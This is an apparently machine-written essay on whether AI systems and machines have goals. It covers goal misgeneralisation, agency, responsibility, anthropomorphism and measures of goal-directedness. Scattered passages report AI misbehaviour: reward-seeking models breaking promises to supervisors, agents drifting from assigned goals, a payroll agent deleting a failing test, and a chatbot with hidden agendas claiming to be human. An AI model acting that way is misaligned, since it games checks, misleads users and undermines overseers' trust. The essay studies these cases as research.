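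Designers can do a lot to get the goal they want. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it elsewhere too.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training objective for cases where such levels are rare. Suppose 1% of levels have a misplaced coin, and an agent that only runs right gets half of those coins. It still succeeds in 99.5% of levels, so training on the average score does little to correct it. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one. It averages half a coin on the levels with a misplaced coin, so training that minimises the worst regret will concentrate on them. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust to misgeneralisation,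 though they did not always find the ideal policy. How closely a learned goal matches the designers' goal thus depends on how well training separates the designers' goal from the alternatives.

### Goals in language-model agents

A language model can learn a more troublesome substitute for the intended goal, which is to get high scores from the program that grades its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with this goal behaves just like one with the intended goal. Similarly, the two goals in CoinRun coincided while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

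In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards by changing that belief. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training.

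| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This is better evidence than a model's remarks about graders, because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. The result doesn't show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. On their account, reward-seeking can also vary with the setting, so a model might show it in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

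The result complicates the idea of a derived goal. People built the grader, so in one sense the goal comes from the developers, but they did not intend it and would like to remove it.

Agents do not always keep to a user's instructions either. *Technical Report* (2025) studied language-model agents on long tasks and found that all of them tended to drift further from their assigned goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something pushed them towards another goal. The more recent agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did better. Their task was to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and they largely kept to this goal under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued in the same direction. The payroll agent also works from a record of what has happened so far, so its behaviour may come to depend on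 the last agent's mistakes as well as on the company's request.

Objects can have a similar effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. In a version without the door, the key was useless, but its presence still influenced the agent's behaviour. This looks like a mild version of the key-collecting in the earlier experiment, except that nobody in this study had rewarded the agent for picking up keys.

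All these tasks came with a goal, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People in the same task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. So although the models had learned from human writing, they did not simply copy human choices. The similarity between copies suggests that their choices came from their shared training, as one would expect if every copy starts from the same weights and has no separate history.

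### When does a learning system count as an agent?

In 2022, Butlin argued that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks in which a model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. If the training rewards whole sequences of these steps, the resulting system seems to meet Butlin's condition.

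Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single condition with five dimensions, on each of which a system can score higher or lower:

- goal-directedness, or how far it seeks and maintains certain states
- autonomy, or how far it starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned
- efficacy, or how directly it affects the world without a person in between
- planning, or how far ahead it can arrange steps towards a goal
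- intentionality, or whether it acts for reasons it can reflect on.

The payroll agent scores well on planning and efficacy, since it edits files and runs programs itself. It scores lower on autonomy because it waits for a request. Its score for intentionality is uncertain because people disagree about whether writing out and revising reasons for a step amounts to reflecting on reasons of its own. The CoinRun agent scores lower on most counts, as it acts only inside a game and has no reasons to reflect on.

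For Dung, a highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally provide, as a cat acquires new preferences during its life. By this standard, running past the coin counts in favour of the agent's autonomy, although its designers would call it a failure. A child who does what nobody taught her may also be both independent and wrong. But a system can have goals in Dung's sense without caring about anything, provided that attributing those goals to it helps people predict, understand or control it.

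### Who is responsible?

Popa cares whose goals a computer pursues mainly because the answer bears on who is responsible for what it does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers cannot predict or control everything they learn to do. In one of his examples, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment, collides with a child and injures them. The manufacturer did not program the collision, and blaming the toy seems pointless.

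Popa replies that the gap appears only when people leave human goals out of the account. The designers wanted a toy that would entertain children, within limits set by other norms, such as safety. They should have tested the toy against both the goal and the norms, and the institutions that approved it may share the responsibility. This account explains well who ought to fix the toy, but it is less clear that it always identifies somebody to blame, since Popa agrees with Matthias that people are not to blame for what they could not fully control. Research on misgeneralisation narrows the gap, because designers who know that a system may learn the wrong goal can test for this before release, for example by moving the coin, and whether they run such a test is within their control.

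Ferreira reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the machine's goals are human ones. While a mandate is in force, its holder is responsible for what the agent does. Otherwise, the current owner is. So the company is responsible for the deleted payroll test even though it never wanted the test deleted, much as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog chases a cyclist. People can remain responsible for a machine even if Popa is wrong about whose goals it has.

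Having goals of its own would not make a computer morally responsible. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defines a morally responsible agent as one whom it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish for an action. A cat that kills a bird is pursuing its own goal, but it would be a mistake to blame the cat.

### Could a machine's goals matter morally?

What happens to a cat matters morally, even though the cat is not responsible for what it does. Most people would say it matters because the cat can suffer. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin describes sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for moral standing and perhaps necessary. If it is necessary, a machine could have goals of its own and still have no interests that matter morally. A reward of 10 is a number that changes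 the network's weights, and showing that the network feels anything when it receives one would require a further argument.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also examines more robust kinds of agency, including the capacity to reflect and to act rationally, with reinforcement learning as one of its case studies. It concedes that it is unclear what these capacities require. If meeting Butlin's condition were enough for moral standing, programs that have learned to play old Atari games would have moral standing, and it is hard to believe that switching off such a program wrongs it. Dung's fifth dimension is much more demanding. It would exclude those programs but might not exclude every language-model agent.

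If a machine had interests because of its goals, those interests would presumably depend on the goals it had learned, not the ones its makers intended. If the CoinRun agent had an interest, it would be in reaching the far end of the level, and bringing it the coin would not benefit it.

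## Is it a pathetic fallacy to attribute goals to machines?

One could object that saying the CoinRun agent wants to reach the end of the level commits the pathetic fallacy, the error of seeing human feelings in inanimate things. ("Pathetic" here means "to do with emotion".) John Ruskin named the error in *Of the 'pathetic fallacy'* (1856), a chapter in the third volume of *Modern Painters*. The chapter's best-known example is Charles Kingsley's line about people rowing a drowned girl ashore over "the cruel, crawling foam". Ruskin objects that the foam is not cruel and does not crawl, and that grief makes it look that way.

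Ruskin did not condemn all such language equally. A poet who calls a crocus a spendthrift because of its gold cup does not expect to be believed. Ruskin forgives Kingsley's line because, although it misdescribes the foam, it conveys the sorrow accurately. He has no patience with writers who use such phrases out of habit, without feeling. Engineers usually speak in this way when they say that a program wants more memory.

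One of Ruskin's examples is about will more than feeling. Coleridge wrote that the last red leaf on a tree "dances as often as dance it can", and Ruskin complains that Coleridge imagines a will in the leaf and confuses "its powerlessness with choice". People now make much the same complaint about attributing goals to machines. But Ruskin also says that a false appearance is "entirely unconnected with any real power or character in the object". The wind shakes the leaf, and nothing in the leaf steers it. A torpedo has the power to turn towards a noise, so the claim that it is after the ship is connected with something real in it, unlike the claim that it hates the ship.

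### False, meaningless or misleading

Someone who objects to "the torpedo is trying to reach the ship" may mean that the statement is false, just as "the foam is cruel" is false. If so, evidence about the torpedo could in principle show that the objector is wrong.

A bolder objection is that saying a machine has goals is a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated such mistakes with a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. On this view, asking whether a torpedo has goals is like asking whether the number seven is heavy. No experiment could settle the question, and denying that the torpedo has a goal would be as odd as asserting it.

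A milder objection is that saying a machine has a goal is a figure of speech that misleads people who take it literally. Electricians sometimes say that current "wants" to get to earth by the easiest route. This is harmless unless an apprentice concludes that current takes only that route. Current divides among all the available routes, which can include the apprentice's body.

If having a goal means responding to disturbances in a certain way, it is hard to argue that attributing goals to machines is a category mistake. People can dispute that definition, but it makes sense to ask whether a thermostat meets it. The other two objections need more attention.

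### Programs that want things

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that human metaphors did great damage in his field. In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, Dijkstra (1983) complained of hearing about programs "wanting to do things" and called anthropomorphism, the description of non-human things in human terms, the worst of computing's misleading metaphors. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, Dijkstra (1985) recalled watching a film of amoebae with about a hundred other scientists. One amoeba divided until only a thin thread joined its halves. When the thread broke, the whole audience sighed with relief, as if two individuals had got free of each other.

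Dijkstra also told a mock history of physics in which stones fall because they want to be at the centre of the earth, and heavy stones are heavier because they are more eager to get there. Then Galileo discovers that heavy stones fall no faster than light ones, so the heavy stones must also be lazier. The story illustrates that desires explain nothing if a theorist can add a new one whenever a prediction fails.

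Dijkstra's objection to such talk about programs is more technical. A programmer who imagines what a program is trying to do will follow it through particular runs, and there are usually too many of these to check. A program with 20 yes-or-no branches in a row has over a million (2²⁰) possible paths. Dijkstra preferred to reason about the program's text. For instance, to check a program that adds up a list, it is enough to show that the running total always equals the sum of the items so far. This is true at the start and each step keeps it true, so the final total is right however long the list is.

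That is good advice for proving programs correct, but it does not show that no program has a goal. It is also hard to follow with a trained network, because the network's behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote and there is often no exact statement of what it should do. The case against metaphor is contested even in teaching. In *Dijkstra Was Wrong About 'Radical Novelty'*, Guzdial cites growing research on how students learn computing through metaphors. Dijkstra also worried that people who describe machines in human terms start to describe humans in mechanical ones, a habit that Jonas had noticed among the cyberneticians.

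In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who named parts of their programs after mental abilities. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

GOAL was another of McDermott's examples, and his renaming test works well for goals. A programmer can store the number 20 under the label GOAL, but the label doesn't affect what the program does. It matters whether the program compares the room's temperature with that number and acts on the difference. The torpedo passes the test too, since an engineer could discover that it turns towards noise even from a circuit diagram full of meaningless codes. The payroll agent is an exception. The model's output depends on the words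 of the task, so they are part of the mechanism as well as a description of it. Replacing "get the tests to pass" with "G0034" would change the agent's behaviour.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished real mental states from "as-if" intentionality, where intentionality is the way beliefs and desires are about something. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire for water, while a gardener who says "my lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn behaves in some ways as if it wanted water. Searle argued that without this distinction everything would count as having a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

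Searle is right that describing something as if it had a desire doesn't show that it has one. But this settles whether machines have goals only if a goal is a mental state. Taylor thought purposes required beliefs and desires, while Bennett explained beliefs and desires in terms of a simpler notion of a goal. If Bennett is right, a thermostat could have an as-if desire for warmth and a real tendency to bring the room back to 20 degrees.

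### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that even a thermostat could have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's story of asking him which ones. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, or just right. Searle told the story as an example of exaggerated claims about computers. McCarthy admitted that he was partly trying to provoke, but he defends the claim quite carefully in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

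McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, because people can understand thermostats without it. He also ascribes one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK, but no opinions about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

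McCarthy also sets standards for a good ascription. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly with what the machine detects, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions account for the behaviour equally well, the more economical one is better. A stone that does not change or behave therefore gets no beliefs. Complexity is not enough to justify an ascription either, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car. These standards answer Dijkstra's lazy stones fairly well, because inventing a desire to explain away a failed prediction makes the ascription less economical.

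When McCarthy's own heating system made it too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Describing the faults in mental terms helps tell them apart, since a false belief points to a sensor and a failed attempt points to a valve. A sceptic could say "sensor fault" and "valve fault" instead, but McCarthy notes that the description in terms of beliefs stays much the same across thermostats that measure and represent temperature differently.

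McCarthy's claim that such ascriptions are legitimate is less secure. If a householder wants the room at 20 degrees and the furnace fails, she may light a fire or call a plumber, while the thermostat keeps sending the same signal. McCarthy refuses to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he ascribes each mental quality separately. That is reasonable when X is having a sense of humour, but trying other means seems to be part of wanting something. "Wants" therefore conveys much less about the thermostat than about the householder. It conveys more about the payroll agent than about the thermostat, because the agent tries other means.

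### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle take the physical stance and trace the electrical activity in its circuits. Someone who knows what each part of the program is for can take the design stance. Most players take the intentional stance, in which they assume the program wants to win and ask what a sensible player would do next.

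People disagree about what taking the intentional stance commits them to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implication. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. This is closer to the view of Dennett, who thought that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way, and that the patterns the stance picks out are real.

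In a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", Dennett explained this in terms of compression. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every item. Suppose a log records 1,000 turns by a torpedo, each to the left or the right. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Suppose we also have a record of where the noise was, and the rule "turn towards the noise" gets 990 of the turns right. Each exception's position in the log takes about 10 bits to record, so the ten exceptions take about 100 bits, plus a few more for the rule. If the torpedo had turned at random, the rule would have failed about 500 times, and listing the exceptions this way would take about 5,000 bits. Whether the rule saves space therefore doesn't depend on the observer, who only decides whether to look for the pattern.

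A short description does not have to mention a goal. Newton's laws compress the movements of the planets without one. Dennett replied that the intentional stance lets us see patterns that a purely physical description misses. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for shares. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, the payroll agent could get the tests to pass with many different sequences of commands, and a complete record of the electrical activity in one run would not by itself show what those sequences have in common.

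*AI and World Models* (2026) uses "intentional stance" differently from Dennett, to mean an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse, and calls applying it to language models a misconception. Dennett's stance can also go wrong with language models, by producing bad predictions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the text it receives, and that it readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. This is a good reason to expect some bad predictions. A chess program plays to win in every game, while a language model may argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next. Attributing a goal to an agent may therefore help us predict its behavior well during one task but help very little in predicting what the same model will do elsewhere.

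### Triangles and rainclouds

Psychologists have found that people attribute goals on very little evidence. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door, and went in and out of it. They asked the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and they typically described the large triangle as bullying the other two shapes.

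The students were wrong if they meant it literally, since a cardboard triangle can't chase anything. But they were detecting a pattern that Heider and Simmel had created by moving the shapes between frames to produce those paths. Their mistake was to attribute the purpose to the shapes rather than to the people who moved them.

Children also see purposes in nature. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen calls this "promiscuous teleology" and attributes it to a tendency to treat natural things as if somebody had designed them. In a typical task, an experimenter asks why there are many rainclouds where a certain animal lives. The child can answer that cold and warm air rubbed together in the sky, or that the clouds are there to give the animal water. Primary-school children tend to accept the second kind of explanation, while Western-educated adults mostly do not. The tendency doesn't seem to vanish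 in adulthood, though. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset found that American students accepted more purpose-based explanations of nature when they had only a few seconds to answer.

In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that the children's answers may not express a belief in design. They point out that infants can already tell animate beings from artefacts, so it would be strange for older children to confuse the two. It would also be strange for Indigenous adults to be confused about what causes things in nature, since many of them know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults. The three researchers suggest that "clouds are for raining" expresses a relation from a particular point of view, such as that of an animal that needs water. When researchers asked preschool children why birds go up in trees, one child said, "Because they love living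 there." On this account, people should be willing to give one thing several purposes, since a tree can be a home to a bird and food to an insect.

This is a plausible account of what the children mean, though an animal's need for water is still a poor explanation of how the clouds got there. It gives less support to attributing goals to machines, because neither a cloud's usefulness to an animal nor a thermostat's usefulness to a householder gives it a goal. Kelemen's theory doesn't show that such attributions are mistaken either, because thermostats really are designed, as she thinks children wrongly believe clouds to be.

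### What people see in chatbots

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. This seems similar to how people responded to the moving triangles, but other experiments suggest that people are more cautious about attributing intentions.

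*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The researchers based the three videos on Dennett's three stances. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. "Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, along with free will and self-awareness.

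| Group of capacities | After the companion video | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

A five-minute video changed people's ratings, but even those who saw language models presented as companions rated the group that includes intentions only about 2 on average. This is consistent with the study of ChatGPT, since most people can attribute "some" experience to a system while giving it a very low score. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the effect of the companion video again in 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system. The videos did not clearly change how often people agreed with the system overall. But when its answers contradicted themselves, people who had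 watched the machine video agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all participants.

In a longer study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion built on language models that did have something like an agenda. Before each session, one model wrote conversational goals for Day, which the participants could not see. Sometimes Day's instructions were to pursue a topic in depth even if the participant tried to avoid it, and at other times to "get bored" and change the subject. The persistence made participants more inclined to see intentions in Day and sometimes made them feel pushed, while the changes of subject looked to them like a deliberate attempt to take over. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." When the researchers revealed the hidden goals, some participants felt empowered and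 others felt disenchanted.

The participants who suspected an agenda were partly right, because the model that wrote Day's replies received the hidden goals along with every message. But its remarks about being bored came from an instruction and are very poor evidence of boredom. Day also told one participant that it was not an AI and had just eaten leftover pizza. Someone who was right about Day's goal could therefore still be mistaken about nearly everything else. Yun and colleagues did not test a chatbot without hidden goals, so their study can't show how often people would have suspected an agenda where there was none.

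### Does a bias make an attribution false?

People see goals in the moving triangles, which have none. This bias makes their impression that a machine has a goal much weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the impression evidence against a goal. Suppose that people see a goal in 95% of things that have one and in 60% of things that don't, and that a certain machine is equally likely to have a goal or not. If somebody sees a goal in it, the chance that it has one rises from 50% to 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%. If people saw goals in only 5% of things without them, the chance would rise to 95%.

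Changing the circumstances gives better evidence of whether something has a goal. Heider and Simmel's large triangle follows the same path every time the film runs, whatever anyone puts in its way, while the torpedo turns when the ship turns. People can notice this difference however prone they are to see goals everywhere.

The philosopher Tim Dean warns against projecting human thoughts and feelings onto AI, but he also has a separate reason for doubting that its goals are its own. In *Machine without a ghost*, Dean (2026) writes that current AI has at most the desires and intentions that its developers implant, and that nobody has seen one develop its own. The CoinRun agent is a problem for this claim, since nobody set it the goal of running to the end of the level. Dean could reply that running to the right is not an intention, but his argument would then depend on an account of what an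 intention is rather than on the human tendency to project.

### Are a bacterium's goals in the eye of the observer?

Some defenders of machine goals argue that objections to them also apply to organisms. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) respond to critics who think that a program's behaviour is meaningful only to an observer, whereas sugar means something to a bacterium because of its metabolism. They reply that the bacterium's behaviour also follows entirely from its own state and the natural forces at work in it, so if following rules means that a program's goals exist only in the observer's mind, the same must be true of the bacterium's goals.

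This argument works against a critic whose only objection to attributing goals to programs is that they follow rules. But Botelho and colleagues believe that human behaviour also emerges from rule-following mechanisms, so by the same argument human goals would exist only in an observer's mind. That observer's own goals would then need another observer. The problem comes from assuming that a complete account in terms of forces leaves no room for real goals. Without that assumption, the comparison could equally show that the bacterium and the program both have real goals.

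Botelho and colleagues' solution is to let a system observe itself. They imagine a robot that welds panels onto car doors and fits the doors to cars. At first it just follows its program. Then, using their algorithms, it learns from watching its own actions that its behaviour looks directed at certain results. It comes to classify a broken welding station as bad because the breakdown hinders those results. They call such concerns "cold" because the robot need not feel anything. They say it does not matter whether the system really has goals as long as it sees itself as having them.

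But a system could be wrong about its own goal. If the CoinRun agent had a module that described its goal as getting the coin, the description would be false, and moving the coin would reveal the error. The description must misrepresent something about the agent's behaviour, so the agent's goal can't consist only in how it describes itself.

The comparison with bacteria also leaves out that a bacterium, unlike a program, rebuilds itself, which is the difference that matters most to the organisational account. Botelho and colleagues answer that organisms do not create everything from within, because they do not create electrical or gravitational forces. But organisational closure requires only that an organism make the structures that channel those forces, such as its membrane. A bacterium will starve without food whether or not a biologist chooses to describe its swimming as a search for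 food.

### Missing a goal that is there

People can also fail to see goals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to recognise humanlike traits in animals that have them. McCarthy thought that scientists in general lost more by "positivistic timidity" than by boldness, provided they were willing to take back their mistakes. He imagined a strict behaviourist who tries to work out how a computer functions without supposing that it has a memory or a control unit inside, and gets nowhere.

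Much of the danger Dean describes comes from crediting a chatbot with a conscience or affection, and people can refuse to do that while still asking what its replies tend to cause. Treating a chatbot as only a machine with no aims sounds safest, and the results of the machine video suggest that this attitude may help people notice when an answer contradicts itself. But someone who took it too literally while talking to Day would have dismissed a correct suspicion that something was steering the conversation.

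An engineer who finds that the payroll agent has deleted a failing test faces a similar choice. If she treats the deletion as a random fault, she may only restore the test and lock the file. If she supposes the agent is directed at getting the tests to pass, she will also check whether it has altered the program that runs them. If she decides it is out to cheat the company, she may waste a week looking for stolen money. She can compare these descriptions by locking the test file, giving the agent the same task again and seeing what it changes.

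## Can goal-directedness be measured, and relative to what?

An engineer who locks the payroll agent's test file and reruns the task is comparing descriptions of the agent by what they predict. Some computer scientists have tried to turn such comparisons into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of description. A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually makes the best available move towards it. They calculate how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour, then use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

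### Five moves on a grid

Suppose something makes five moves on a grid, all to the right. The grid contains 16 possible targets, and every move brings it closer to the same target and no other. If it chooses among four directions at random, the probability of these moves is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. If it is an agent that makes the correct move 90% of the time, and each target is equally likely to be its goal, the probability is 0.9⁵/16, or about 0.037. The moves are therefore about 38 times as probable under the agent description as under the random one.

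But a random device is a weak alternative. A stronger one moves right 90% of the time, whatever is there. If the observer allows four such devices, one for each direction, and considers them equally likely, the probability of the five moves is 0.9⁵/4, or about 0.15. The device description is now four times better than the agent description, although the moves are the same.

Observing more behaviour can change the result again. Suppose somebody builds a wall, so that the only way to the target is up, right twice and down, and the thing goes that way. The agent description gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9, while the device that favours moving right gives the moves up and down only about 0.033 each. Those two moves each favour the agent description by 27 to 1, and it is now ahead by about 180 to 1 overall. A critic could then propose a device that also goes round walls, but there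 are many devices that complicated, so each starts with a smaller share of the probability.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules.

| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
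|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fit this path better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but the agent description fit better when they allowed the agent to change goals.

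The answer therefore depends on the observer's prior assumptions about which devices and agents are possible and how likely each one is, as Orseau and colleagues accept. They think a thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves is much easier to describe by a goal. It can play well just by reacting to the board position, but describing those reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

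The range of possible devices also matters. If the observer counts every possible computer program as a device, some of those programs will contain a goal and a method of planning, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. This limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent description, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which greatly weakens this limit.

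### What if the actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that observing what a system does is not enough to tell whether it has a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideally suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it. Orseau and colleagues could reply that "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as well as a goal does. But that reply works only if the right device is on the list of possible descriptions, and Kenton and colleagues want a test that doesn't depend on this.

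They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but there is ice, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

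0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for instance by making the trip many times.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their policy only if somebody retrained them. At least for simple machines, this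 partly supports Popa's view that a machine's goals come from the people who make it.

The payroll agent's weights are also fixed, but if it learns from a message that the usual test command now deletes files, it will probably look for another way to run the tests. It can therefore adapt, without retraining, to at least some changes in what its actions do.

On this account, the answer depends on which variables the model includes. If a researcher records where the mouse goes but not whether it gets the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. The CoinRun agent, for example, has a critic as well as a part that chooses moves. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents with different aims in a detailed model of such a system, but only one agent in a coarser model.

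### How strong is the evidence for a goal?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and score how well a hypothesized goal predicts a system's choices. Since the system may pursue the goal imperfectly, they consider a model for every level of success, each as random as it can be while still reaching that level. The score is the average log probability that the model that predicts the choices best gives them, minus the log probability that random guessing would give them.

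Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts exactly that, so the score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19, because the measure depends on how systematically its choices relate to the cheese, regardless of direction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

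The score measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated this on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best possible policy went down. The policy was still perfect, but a bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

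They also prove a theorem that bears on Taylor's complaint about the torpedo. If a system's decisions can affect a result only through an intermediate step, the system will score at least as high for the intermediate step as for the result. The torpedo's steering affects whether the ship sinks only by changing where the torpedo goes, so the torpedo must score at least as high for going to certain places as for sinking ships. We therefore can't use the measure to determine which of these, if either, is the torpedo's final goal.

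The score depends on the goal and the variables that the researcher chooses. If the variable is the system's own actions, a system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the researcher can define its goal as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. A low score may mean that the researcher did not think of the right goal.

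### Do language models use their abilities?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many measures confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal that somebody has given it:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

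Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices produce a 15 cm tower on average, and a model with its abilities should reach 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, its score is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To measure each model's capabilities, the researchers also had it do the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block.

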